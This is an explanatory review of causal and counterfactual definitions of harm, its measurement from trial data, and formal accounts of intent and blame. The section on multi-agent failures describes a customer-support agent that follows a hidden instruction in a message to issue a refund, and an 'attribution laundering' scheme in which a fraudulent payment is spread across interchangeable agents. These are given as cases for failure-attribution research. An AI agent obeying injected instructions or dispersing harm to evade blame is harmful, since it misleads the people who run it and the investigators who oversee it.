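Richens and colleagues defend this freedom with two stories that have the same causal model. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Most people would say Alice harmed Bob by robbing him but not by shooting him. Richens and colleagues get these answers by leaving out Alice's effect on Eve in the first story and including it in the second. They justify the difference by citing Alice's reason for shooting Bob, so their choice of paths depends partly on her intention.

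With the natural default that Bob keeps his money or his life, both stories count as harm but not strict harm under the rival definition. It can distinguish them only if the modeller sets a lower default in the second story, such as a painless death. Neither definition can distinguish the stories by their causal structure, so both require a moral judgement from the modeller.

### Innocent people who count as harmful

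In an appendix, Richens and colleagues argue that an action can cause a bad outcome without being harmful. In their main example, a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim to save him. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and the second will shoot if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

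A rescue attempt would have been useless, because the first sharpshooter would have fired. But AC2 allows us to hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire. Then a rescue attempt also stops the second from firing, and the soldier lives, so staying on the bank was an actual cause of his death. The default must be higher than the utility of being dead, because otherwise the sharpshooter who fired would not have harmed the soldier either. It follows that the officer harmed him. H3 doesn't rule this out, because the soldier would have been no worse off with a rescue attempt, so this even counts as strict harm.

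Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in a longer journal version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, accept that nobody has fully solved the problem of defining actual causes. They discuss a simpler case with an officer and two soldiers, one of whom is a spy who does the opposite of what he is told. Whether or not the officer orders them to shoot, one of them will kill the victim. Saying that the officer caused the death is natural if he gives the order but much less natural if he doesn't, although the causal structure is the same. They suggest that one might appeal to the moral difference between ordering a killing and not ordering one, but they set the problem aside because it concerns causation in general. The drowning soldier therefore remains a counterexample to their definition.

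Another of Richens and colleagues' examples doesn't depend on AC2. Eve plans to rob Bob but wouldn't dare if he were holding a golf club. Alice doesn't know this, has no duty to give Bob her clubs, and decides to keep them. Eve robs him. For the robbery to count as a harm, the default must be higher than Bob's utility when robbed. But then Alice also harmed him, because he would have been better off if she had given him the clubs. Beckers and colleagues face this problem because their default utility describes what Bob can expect, so it applies equally to everyone who affected his outcome, whatever their duties. Alice doesn't count as harming Bob if the comparison is instead with a default action of keeping the clubs.

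Comparing outcomes with a default can also miss a real harm. Suppose Alice steals money from Bob, and his colleague Eve takes pity on him and gives him the same amount. If the default is what Bob had at the start, H1 fails and the theft counts as harmless. Richens and colleagues can leave out the path through Eve's gift and measure the harm as the full amount stolen.

They also object that the definition is impractical because it requires searching through every alternative action and every set of variables one might hold fixed. Their own model of drug doses has a continuous action and a continuous outcome, so one can't list all the possibilities. The published definition assumes that each variable has finitely many values. One could divide the doses into steps, but the number of combinations would grow quickly in a model with many variables.

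Beckers and colleagues admit that deciding whether an action harmed someone is intractable in general. The problem is DP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and the time needed to solve it probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. They expect most disputes about harm to involve only a few variables with a few values each. That assumption seems reasonable for a court examining one accident, but much less so for a learning system that has to estimate harm before every action.

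### Who sets the default

Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default utility. They regard disagreement about the default as a feature of the definition, because it explains why people disagree about harm. For example, people may agree on everything that happened when a doctor ended the life of a patient in great pain, but disagree about what level of welfare the patient could have expected.

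Beckers and colleagues give a similar example about software that reads brain scans. It is more accurate than human doctors overall, but it misses one patient's operable tumour and the patient dies. The family says that a human would probably have found the tumour. The hospital says that using the software was the best policy, so only the outcomes possible under that policy should be considered. Beckers and colleagues suggest modelling this as a disagreement about the default.

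This makes the disagreement clearer but doesn't resolve it. The choice of default in the golf club cases depends on what Robin is entitled to expect, which is a moral judgement made before the definition can be used. The designers of an autonomous system have to make this judgement in advance, whereas a court can hear arguments about it after the event. A company that wants its product to look harmless also has a reason to choose a low default.

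Philosophers have not agreed on an answer either. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) defends a causal account with a historical baseline. A simple version of that baseline is how well off the person was before the event. By that standard, the American waiter isn't harmed, because he has no less money than he had before the meal. Justin Klocksiem has tried to solve the problem of failing to benefit by distinguishing between harm occurring and an agent doing harm. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raise three sets of problems for his approach in *Doing Harm*.

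### Measuring how much harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, extend the definition to amounts of harm. If an action caused outcome o rather than o′, the harm relative to o′ is

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}.

The total harm is the largest such value over all the alternatives. It can't exceed the gap between the actual outcome and the default, or the gap between the actual outcome and the best alternative.

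For example, suppose the bill at a restaurant is $100, the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, and the default is a $20 tip. Alice can leave at most $5. If she leaves $5, she does no harm, because she couldn't have left more. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she instead has $30, any tip of $20 or more does no harm, although the waiter would prefer $30.

An agent that minimises expected harm can make different choices from one that maximises expected utility. Suppose that medication keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5, while surgery cures 99% of patients, with a utility of 1, and kills the rest, with a utility of 0. If the default is full health, the formula gives an expected harm of 0.495 for medication and 0.005 for surgery. (The paper gives 0.5 and 0.01, but the ranking is the same.) If the patient is used to the medication and the default is 0.5, the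 expected harm is zero for medication and still 0.005 for surgery, so the agent that minimises expected harm chooses medication.

Beckers and colleagues see this as a sensible way to avoid risking a bad outcome when a good enough one is certain. But the agent would make the same choice even if surgery killed only one patient in a billion, because improvements above the default don't count.

The two groups also disagree about the example from the previous section, in which both treatments have an 80% survival rate. Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with no treatment and find that treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10% of patients. Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with every other option:

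- Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients. It fails to save 20%, and four-fifths of those would have survived on treatment 2.
- Treatment 2 harms 20%. It kills all of the patients who die on it, including those whom the disease would have killed anyway.

Both definitions favour treatment 1. Richens and colleagues object that people normally judge a drug's harms against a placebo, not against the best possible treatment for each patient. The amount of harm under the rival definition also depends on which drugs exist. If treatment 2 had never been invented, treatment 1 would count as harming nobody, since everyone who dies on it would also have died untreated. Once treatment 2 exists, treatment 1 counts as harming 16% of patients, although its effects have not changed.

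Beckers and colleagues object in turn that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who never treats anyone causes no harm. An agent that only minimised harm would then prefer no treatment to treatment 2. But Richens and colleagues' agent also values survival, so it would leave patients untreated only if it was highly averse to harm.

### Small risks and large groups

Adding up expected harms can give results that few people accept. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a driverless car has a fatal accident on one trip in a million at the speed limit and one in two million at 80% of the limit. The slower speed has both higher expected utility and lower expected harm, but most people still want a car that drives at the limit.

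To account for this, they multiply the harm in each setting by a weight that depends on the setting's probability. The weighted expected harm is

Σ w(P(setting)) · harm in that setting.

If w gives one-in-two-million risks a weight of zero, the weighted harm of driving at the limit is lower. In other cases people give small risks too much weight. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more people died as a result.

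The weights can describe how people react to risk without being a good guide for policy. Over a billion trips, driving at the limit would cause about 500 extra deaths, and the zero weight excludes them all. Beckers and colleagues say policymakers will have to consider both how people weigh risks and how they should.

Summing harm across people raises further problems. In a standard example, a hospital could kill a healthy passer-by, Billy, and use his organs to save five patients. Killing him would maximise total utility. Beckers and colleagues say that if the default is for everyone to continue in their current state of health, killing Billy harms him and sparing him harms nobody.

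This works only if the default for the five patients is as low as dying without a transplant. If their default is being alive, as it was for Batman, then sparing Billy harms all five, because it causes them to fall below their default when killing him would have saved them. Minimising total harm then again favours killing Billy. The definition gives the intended answer only because the choice of default already assumes that the patients have no claim to his organs.

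Beckers and colleagues also consider fairness. If two policies each cause one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, it still matters whether those people are a random selection or all belong to one poor minority. They propose listing the groups that need protection and adding a penalty α to a policy's total harm if the average harm in any of these groups exceeds the population average by more than β. If α is large enough, a policy that treats no group unfairly always ranks above one that does. The policymaker must also choose α, β and the list of groups.

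### Attributing harm among several AI agents

Investigators can often rerun software after a failure, which they usually can't do with a highway accident. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) calls for a reporting standard based on such reruns. Other recent work tries to identify the step or agent that caused a failure by changing part of a recorded run and letting the rest play out.

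*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The call that issues the refund only carries out an earlier decision. To find the decisive step, Shah's software keeps everything before a given step unchanged, has the model redo that step, and runs the rest many times to measure how often the bad outcome recurs.

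Redoing an early, irrelevant step can also seem to prevent the failure, because the later, decisive step is then redone too. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a new decision still makes a statistically clear difference.

When two steps cause a failure only in combination, testing them one at a time makes each look fully responsible. The software also computes Shapley values, which divide credit or blame by averaging the difference each step makes across all combinations of the others. In a test on an artificial model with two equally responsible steps, those steps received values of 0.44 and 0.45, and a third received almost zero. Shah checked the method only on artificial models whose answers were known in advance. The reruns use fresh randomness, so they show what tends to happen from that step onwards, not what would have happened in the original run.

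*CausalFlow* (2026) is inspired by Halpern and Pearl. It has a language model write several corrected versions of a step, and counts the step as responsible for the failure if any of them leads to success when the later steps run again. Because it holds none of the later steps fixed, this is a but-for test and can miss causes in cases of preemption. It may also blame a step that contained no mistake, if a better version could have made up for a mistake made elsewhere.

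Preemption matters most when several agents can do the same job. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, warn of "attribution laundering", in which a harmful act is spread across interchangeable agents so that no single agent makes a difference. Suppose agent A makes a fraudulent payment, and agent B would have made it if A hadn't. Removing either agent alone wouldn't prevent the payment.

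Sardianos and colleagues propose handling this with the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. An investigator reruns the system without A while holding B to what it actually did, which was nothing. The payment doesn't happen, so A was an actual cause.

They also propose a number that shows how far the harm came from the combination of agents. Let v(S) be the fall in the probability of harm when we remove the agents in S, and let 𝒜 be the set of all agents. Then

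ρ = [v(𝒜) − Σ v({a})] / v(𝒜),

where the sum runs over the individual agents. In the payment example, removing both agents prevents the harm and removing either one alone does not, so ρ = (1 − 0) / 1 = 1. If the payment had needed both agents, removing either would have prevented it, and ρ would be (1 − 2) / 1 = −1.

HANSARD is a proposed design that nobody has yet tested as a working system. Reruns may be impossible to trust if a company changes its model without notice. Many honest systems include backup agents for reliability, and these would also produce a high ρ. The method takes the harm as given and looks for its causes, so it uses AC2 but has no default utility. It would therefore have the drowning soldier problem, in which an agent that did nothing and could not have prevented the harm may still count as a cause.

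## Whether counterfactual harm can be measured and should guide choices

In Richens and colleagues' main example, treatment 2 kills 10% of patients who would have lived untreated. That figure depends on their assumption that allergy and robustness are independent, and no randomised trial of the treatment could have confirmed it. Statisticians disagree about whether a doctor, or a program that advises doctors, should use such a figure.

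### What a trial shows about harm

A randomised trial compares groups that are alike on average, so the survival rate in each group estimates what the whole population's rate would be if everyone were treated as that group was. To count the people harmed, we would need to know how each person would fare with and without the treatment, but the trial shows only one of these outcomes because each patient is in only one group.

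When the outcome is survival, there are four kinds of patient: those who live with or without the treatment, those it saves, those it kills, and those who die either way. Since benefit minus harm equals the gain in utility, the gain in survival measured in a trial equals the share of patients saved minus the share killed. For treatment 2, which raises survival from 50% to 80%, the difference is 30 percentage points.

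The trial doesn't determine either share by itself, but it does limit them. Everyone the treatment kills would survive untreated, so they can't be more than 50% of patients. They also die when treated, so they can't be more than 20%. If p₀ is the untreated survival rate, p₁ the treated one and k the share killed, then

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ k ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

Statisticians call these the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds. Here they put k between 0 and 20%, and the trial results fit every value in that range.

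Other information can narrow the range. Suppose a blood test divides the patients into two equal groups. In one group, treatment raises survival from 10% to 90%, and in the other it lowers survival from 90% to 70%. The overall survival rates are still 50% without treatment and 80% with it. But the treatment kills at most 10% of the first group and between 20% and 30% of the second, so it kills between 10% and 20% of all patients.

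Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, note that observational data can also help. In records of patients who chose for themselves, anyone the treatment would kill either went without it and survived or took it and died. If these two groups make up 5% of the records, the treatment can harm at most 5% of that population.

Researchers often assume that patients who do well on one treatment also tend to do well on another. This is plausible, since some people are healthier than others, but no experiment can test it. In *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) expect background data such as blood tests to help little when outcomes are continuous, because the bounds on harm usually remain too wide to be useful.

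### Counterfactual and interventionist harm

Sawant and Stensrud compare two definitions of harm. A new treatment causes counterfactual harm if some patients do worse on it than they would have done on the standard treatment. It causes interventionist harm if average utility is lower on the new treatment than on the standard one. Once someone has chosen the utilities, a trial can settle whether a treatment causes interventionist harm. In the model of Richens and colleagues, Treatment 2 causes counterfactual harm, but it raises the survival rate and so causes no interventionist harm.

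Several researchers besides Richens and colleagues have developed the counterfactual definition. Nathan Kallus worked out bounds on the share of people a treatment harms. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl used counterfactuals to personalise treatment decisions. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang gave harm more weight than benefit and judged each policy by the worst case that fits the data.

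Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach of Pearl and his collaborators "dangerously misguided". They object to caring about an outcome that never happens and nobody can observe. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, add that when the outcome is death, more people will generally die under the policy the counterfactual approach recommends.

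Sarvet and Stensrud are right that the counterfactual rule can lead to more deaths. If a death caused and a life saved have equal weight, the rule selects the treatment with the higher survival rate. The two approaches differ on survival only when harm has extra weight, and then any departure from maximising survival means more deaths. People who think killing is worse than failing to save may accept those deaths. Their disagreement with Sarvet and Stensrud on this point is ethical, so better data wouldn't resolve it.

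Sarvet and Stensrud also doubt that the four kinds of patient exist, since nobody has direct evidence of them. Koch and colleagues reply that statisticians should find the best decision for whatever values the decision-maker holds, without prescribing those values. That is a fair answer to the ethical objection, but it isn't evidence that the four kinds exist.

### The Russian roulette argument

In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) argue that giving harm extra weight can lead to absurd advice. Suppose a player has to choose between two guns, one that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. The player should obviously take the second. But if the first gun is the status quo, a rule that gives a death caused by switching twice the weight of a life saved can favor keeping the first.

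If the two guns' outcomes are independent, switching saves the player with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 and kills the player with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. If a life saved scores 0.5 and a death caused scores −1, switching has an expected score of 3/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so an agent following the rule would keep the more dangerous gun.

Gelman and Mikhaeil solve the problem by treating the outcome as random even for a particular player. The player has a 5/6 chance of surviving with one gun and a 6/7 chance with the other, and no hidden fact about the player makes the second gun deadly. Switching therefore raises the chance of survival by 1/42. The rule gives this gain half weight, so switching scores +1/84.

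They contrast this with two antidotes for a snakebite. The first fails for the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition, and the second fails for the 1/7 with an unrelated condition. The numbers are the same, but switching now kills particular people who would have lived. Gelman and Mikhaeil still treat each person's outcomes as fixed in this case, so the rule still favours the first antidote.

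The line between the two cases isn't always clear. In another of their examples, a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and could instead lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7. The outcomes are fixed, but the two groups don't differ in any relevant way, so it could make sense to treat the outcomes as random. The right model therefore depends partly on why someone wants to give harm extra weight.

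Koch and colleagues reply that the original advice is not always absurd. Suppose 1/6 of arrested people would be rearrested before trial if a judge released them, and 1/7 would be if the judge set cash bail. Under the same independence assumption, bail prevents about 14% of them from being rearrested and causes about 12% to be rearrested. A judge who thinks the state should be especially careful not to cause harm might reasonably choose release.

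They also find a problem with the solution. One can write the same rule in a different form that agrees with the first whenever each outcome is definitely life or death, but gives −1/21 again when applied to chances. The form that Gelman and Mikhaeil use always picks the gun with the higher survival rate, so the extra weight on harm no longer affects the choice. The weight can still matter when patients differ, as in their headache example, where some patients have migraines that don't respond to the usual treatment.

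The absurd result also depends on the independence assumption. If k is the probability that the player would survive the first gun but die from the second, switching scores 1/84 − k/2. The survival rates allow any k from 0 to 1/7. Independence makes k 5/42, which gives a score of −1/21. If anyone who survives the first gun would also survive the second, k is 0 and the score is +1/84, as in Gelman and Mikhaeil's solution. The rule's advice therefore depends on the value of k, which no one could learn by firing the guns.

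### The tuberculosis cycle

Sawant and Stensrud have a different objection, which holds even if we know how every patient would fare on every treatment. They describe a hypothetical set of options for latent tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 to 6:

1. death within a year
2. tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics
3. tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics
4. latent tuberculosis
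5. cured, with side effects
6. cured, without side effects

Without treatment, 1/6 of patients die and 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis. On strong antibiotics, half are cured with side effects and half develop the strongly resistant form. On weak antibiotics, 1/6 are cured without side effects and 5/6 develop the form that resists weak antibiotics. If each outcome's utility is its rank, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5, so switching between them causes no interventionist harm.

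The counterfactual comparison requires bounds. Let q be the share of patients who would die untreated and would develop strongly resistant tuberculosis on strong antibiotics. Since only 1/6 die untreated, q is between 0 and 1/6. The only patients who do worse on strong antibiotics are those who go from latent to strongly resistant tuberculosis. They make up 1/2 − q of the population, and everyone else does better. The same method works for the other pairs:

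| Comparison | Share who do better on the first option |
|---|---|
| Strong antibiotics or no treatment | 1/2 to 2/3 |
| Weak antibiotics or strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 |
| No treatment or weak antibiotics | 2/3 to 5/6 |

A hospital that adopts a new treatment whenever the treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms could switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, and then back to no treatment.

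Here is one way six typical patients might respond. It fits all the trial results and assumes that healthier patients tend to do better on every option.

| Number of patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In each of the three comparisons, four patients do better and two do worse. (The appendix to the paper misprints the last outcome in the third row as 6, which would contradict the trial results.)

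The cycle arises because the rule counts people regardless of how much they gain or lose. A patient who ends up with resistant tuberculosis instead of dying counts as one patient helped, and so does a patient who is cured without side effects instead of with them.

The interventionist approach avoids the cycle by ranking treatments by expected utility, but someone must first decide how bad each outcome is, and that decision can change the ranking. Sawant and Stensrud give one scale on which strong antibiotics score 6, weak antibiotics 5 and no treatment about 4.2. Another scale puts the outcomes in the same order but reverses the ranking of treatments, with no treatment scoring about 6.7, weak antibiotics 5.8 and strong antibiotics 5.

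### How far the objection reaches

Sawant and Stensrud also consider rules that give harm extra weight by letting a hospital switch only if the share of patients helped is at least w times the share harmed. If w is above 2, the hospital never adopts either antibiotic. If w is between 1 and 2, the trial results don't determine what it should do. For the six patients above, twice as many gain as lose in every comparison, so the cycle remains for any w up to 2.

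They cite Richens and colleagues as an example of this kind of weighting, but the rule they themselves test still counts people and changes the baseline with each comparison. Richens and colleagues' harm-penalised utility instead measures the size of each loss against one default action. It gives each option a single score, so the resulting ranking can't contain cycles.

Suppose the default for the six patients is no treatment. Strong antibiotics leave two patients 2 points worse off each, and weak antibiotics leave four patients 1 point worse off each, so either treatment has an expected harm of 4/6 of a point. Since all three options have the same expected utility, a harm-averse agent ranks no treatment first and the two antibiotics equal. But if strong antibiotics were the default, the agent would rank them first. Whenever the options have equal expected utility, the agent ranks the default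 at least as high as any other option, because the default has zero harm by definition. Fixing the default makes the ranking consistent, but someone still has to justify the choice of default.

A hospital that updates its default after each switch can also avoid the cycle, provided it measures the size of losses. It switches only if average utility rises by at least λ times the expected harm, where λ is its harm aversion. Every switch that harms anyone therefore raises average utility, so the hospital can't return to where it started.

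An agent using harm-penalised utility also makes transitive choices. If it would switch from A to B and from B to C, it would switch directly from A to C, because no patient can lose more from the direct switch than from the other two combined. The tuberculosis cycle is a strong argument against minimising the number of people harmed one comparison at a time, but it doesn't apply to harm-penalised utility.

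Koch and colleagues answer the objection more generally by proving that rules based on counterfactuals can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, if each option's description includes what would have happened under the others. Choosing strong antibiotics over no treatment then counts as a different option from choosing them over weak antibiotics, so the three choices don't contradict one another. But this does little to help a hospital that follows the rule at every step and ends up back at no treatment.

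They also show that a single utility function covering all the options always gives a transitive ranking. The drawback is that the choice between two treatments may depend on a third that isn't available. In one example, the preference between two options reverses when the third option's chance of a good outcome rises from 1/4 to 3/4.

### Limiting the harm of a shortlist

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, by Eleni Straitouri, Suhas Thejaswi and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez, presents a way to limit how often a shortlist of answers makes an expert get a question wrong that they would have got right alone. A classifier scores every possible answer, and the software lists the top-scoring one plus any others above a threshold. The expert must choose from the list.

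Straitouri and colleagues start from the expert's unaided answer, so they can estimate the harm before anyone uses the system. They still need an assumption about how experts use lists, and they consider two.

The stronger assumption is that, in any individual case, an expert who would find the right answer on a long list would also find it on a shorter list that contains it. Under this assumption, a list causes harm only when the expert would have been right without it and it leaves out the right answer. These cases can be counted from the answers experts give without a list. But no experiment can test the assumption, because that would require observing the same expert with two different lists in exactly the same circumstances.

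The weaker assumption is that, on average, experts are at least as likely to pick the right answer from a shorter list that contains it as from a longer one. Researchers can test this by giving experts different lists, but the assumption implies only a range for the harm. When the right answer is on the list, the share of cases in which the list turns a right answer into a wrong one can't exceed the share the experts would get wrong alone.

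Suppose experts working alone are right in 80% of cases. The list leaves out the right answer in 5% of cases, including 3% in which the expert would have been right alone. Under the stronger assumption, the harm is 3%. Under the weaker one, it could be between 3% and 21%. The upper limit adds the 18% of cases in which the list contains the right answer but experts alone would be wrong.

The method applies conformal risk control, a statistical technique, to past cases to find thresholds that keep average harm below the designer's limit. Straitouri and colleagues tested it on human predictions from two studies and found a trade-off between accuracy and harm. A designer who wants experts to be as accurate as possible when using the software may therefore have to accept that it sometimes misleads experts who would have been right without it.

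### Penalising harm in reinforcement learning

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Jingyi Li, Peng Wu and Chengchun Shi, penalises harm in decisions made over time. Before training, the method estimates the chance that each recorded action led to a worse outcome than a fixed reference action would have. It then subtracts this harm rate, multiplied by a number β, from the observed outcome. A standard learning algorithm searches for the policy with the best total adjusted outcome. The harm rate counts people harmed, as in the tuberculosis example, but comparing every action with the same reference prevents a cycle.

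To estimate the harm rate, Li and colleagues assume that a patient's outcomes under the two actions follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If the action has mean outcome r and the reference action has mean r′, with standard deviations s and s′, then

harm rate = Φ((r′ − r) / √(s² + s′² − 2ρss′)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Data can supply everything in this formula except ρ, which can greatly change the harm rate. Suppose an action improves the average outcome by 1 and both standard deviations are 1. The harm rate is about 24% if ρ = 0 and 16% if ρ = 0.5. It falls to zero as ρ approaches 1, because everyone then gains the same amount. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for ρ.

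The method was tested on an HIV dataset of 8,916 synthetic patients, with monthly measurements over five years and four possible drug combinations. The paper nevertheless calls the application real-world. The table shows the results for ρ = 0.

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the dataset | 3.345 | 38.3% |
| Random treatment | 3.360 | 33.9% |
| Trained without a harm penalty | 6.063 | 26.8% |
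| Trained with β = 3 | 5.324 | 12.2% |
| Trained with β = 5 | 5.112 | 8.1% |
| Trained with β = 7 | 5.095 | 6.5% |

With β = 5, the harm rate falls by about 70% compared with training that ignores harm, and the outcome falls by about 16%. But Li and colleagues measure harm with the same assumed distribution they use in training, so the results don't show that the policy would harm fewer real patients.

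The comparison across values of ρ also looks wrong. The policy trained without a penalty has a harm rate of exactly 26.8% whether ρ is 0, 0.5 or 1. Although that policy doesn't depend on ρ, its harm rate should vary with ρ according to the formula.

Li and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the learned policy's harm approaches that of the best policy for the penalised objective. The proof requires accurate estimates of the harm rate. More patients would improve the estimates of the averages and standard deviations but would not correct an error in ρ.

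### Objectives that data can determine

*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) identifies exactly which objectives avoid this problem. Under standard assumptions, such as no confounding, data can determine how an objective ranks policies in every possible population only if the objective is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on the patient's outcome under just one treatment.

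Such an objective can account for how well patients would have done on a treatment they didn't get. With two options, it always leads to the same choice as some ordinary utility function, but with three or more it can represent preferences that no ordinary utility function can. It can't penalise harm as Richens and colleagues define it, because whether a treatment killed someone depends on a combination of outcomes, namely that they die with it and would have lived without it.

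Richens and colleagues' argument against factual objectives also applies to additive objectives, because additive objectives rank actions the same way in worlds that produce the same data but differ in who is harmed. An agent that reliably avoids needless harm must therefore have causal knowledge that trials of its actions can't provide.

Without that knowledge, a designer can assume the worst case that fits the data, but this can lead to more deaths. Trial data are consistent with treatment 2 having a harm as high as 20%, so an agent with a harm aversion of 2 would give it a worst-case score of 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. No treatment scores 0.5, so the agent would leave all patients untreated, and 30 more in every 100 would die. If the agent knew that the true harm was 10%, it would score the treatment 0.6 and treat the patients.

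## Intention as the reason a policy was chosen

The harm an action causes doesn't depend on why the agent chose it. A recommender that polarises readers by accident may harm them as much as one that polarises them to get more clicks. People and courts still judge the two cases differently. In English law, for example, the killer's intent largely determines whether a killing is murder or manslaughter. Incentive analysis doesn't identify intent either, because it shows what an agent could gain, not why it acted. Researchers who use causal models define the outcomes an agent intends as those that explain why it chose one policy over another.

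### What a definition has to get right

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) takes its requirements for a definition of intent from criminal law, mainly that of England and the United States. Lawyers distinguish two kinds of intent. A person directly intends a result if they act in order to bring it about. They indirectly (or obliquely) intend a result if they know it is practically certain to follow from their action but don't aim at it.

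The Law Commission, which reviews English law, gives the example of someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. The bomber directly intends to get the money and indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. In England, indirect intent can be enough for a murder conviction.

Ashton lists twelve requirements. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, summarise seven of them:

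- The agent must foresee that its action can cause the result.
- The result need not be likely. An assassin who shoots from so far away that they will probably miss still intends to kill.
- The agent's own beliefs about causes and risks count, even if they are wrong.
- Intent doesn't depend on success. Someone who plants a dud bomb, thinking it works, still intends to blow up the plane.
- An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means. In 1960 an English court found that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official.
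- An agent can indirectly intend a side effect.
- An agent intends a future result of its future actions only if it is committed to those actions.

Ashton's own definition of direct intent requires that the agent had a choice, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. The agent counts as aiming at the result if some other action was less likely to cause it. Ashton says that courts reason this way because they can't observe a defendant's thoughts. But this test blurs the distinction between the two kinds of intent. The deaths from the bomb would count as directly intended because the bomber could have made them less likely by staying at home. A causal model with a utility function allows a more precise test of what the agent aimed at.

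### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to its own beliefs. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. The full definition has two stages.

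In the first stage, the agent intends to affect a variable O by doing a if O belongs to some set of variables that meets two conditions:

- If the variables in the set took the values they would have under a, some alternative action would be at least as good for the agent as a.
- No smaller part of the set is enough to achieve this.

The alternatives come from a reference set of actions, which the modeller chooses.

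In the second stage, the agent intends to bring about a particular outcome O = o if it intends to affect O, o is possible under a, and no other possible value of O would give it higher expected utility. Without this stage, we could say that a surgeon who performs a risky operation to save a patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but not which result the surgeon intends.

*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) applies the definition to the plane bombing. The bomber values the insurance money at 100, going shopping instead at 1, and the passengers' deaths at some negative number. If that number is −50, planting the bomb scores 100 − 50 = 50. The table shows what shopping would score if some result of the bomb were guaranteed anyway.

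| Guaranteed result | Score for shopping |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Insurance payment | 101 |
| Explosion, which leads to the payment and the deaths | 51 |
| Deaths only | −49 |

If either the payment or the explosion were guaranteed, shopping would be at least as good for the bomber as planting the bomb, so the bomber intends the payment as an end and the explosion as a means. Guaranteeing the deaths would not make shopping as good, and no larger set of guaranteed outcomes needs to include them. The definition therefore captures direct intent and excludes the deaths, which are a side effect. Ashton points out that it also requires assigning utilities to impossible situations, such as an insurer paying out when no plane has exploded.

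The first stage refers to sets of variables because an agent can have several reasons. Suppose Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were sure to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. If we tested the deaths one at a time, we would conclude that he intended neither. The bomb becomes pointless only if both deaths are guaranteed, so both belong to the smallest sufficient set, and he intends both.

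### Blame without intent, and intent without blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat intention and blameworthiness as separate parts of moral responsibility. Blameworthiness depends on how much the agent could have reduced the chance of an outcome, and at what cost. For an outcome φ, let

δ = max{0, P(φ | do(a)) − P(φ | do(a′))}

be the fall in its probability if the agent had done a′ instead of a. If the two actions cost c(a) and c(a′), the blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is

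δ · [N − max{0, c(a′) − c(a)}] / N.

The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value over all the alternatives. The number N must be greater than the cost of any action, and the larger N is, the less cost reduces blame.

Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and did nothing. Then δ = 1, but if dying costs 90 more than doing nothing and N = 100, Bob's blameworthiness for Tom's death is only 0.1.

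An agent can also be blameworthy for something it didn't intend. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. If we ignore costs, a person who pulls the lever has a blameworthiness of 1 for his death. But they would have pulled it even if doing so wouldn't have killed him, so they didn't intend to kill him.

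Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate the reverse case with an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones poisons Smith, not knowing that Black would otherwise have tried to persuade Jones to shoot Smith. If Black had a 0.75 chance of succeeding, Jones raised the chance of Smith's death from 0.75 to 1, so his blameworthiness is 0.25. If Black was certain to succeed, Jones's blameworthiness is zero, even though he intended to kill Smith.

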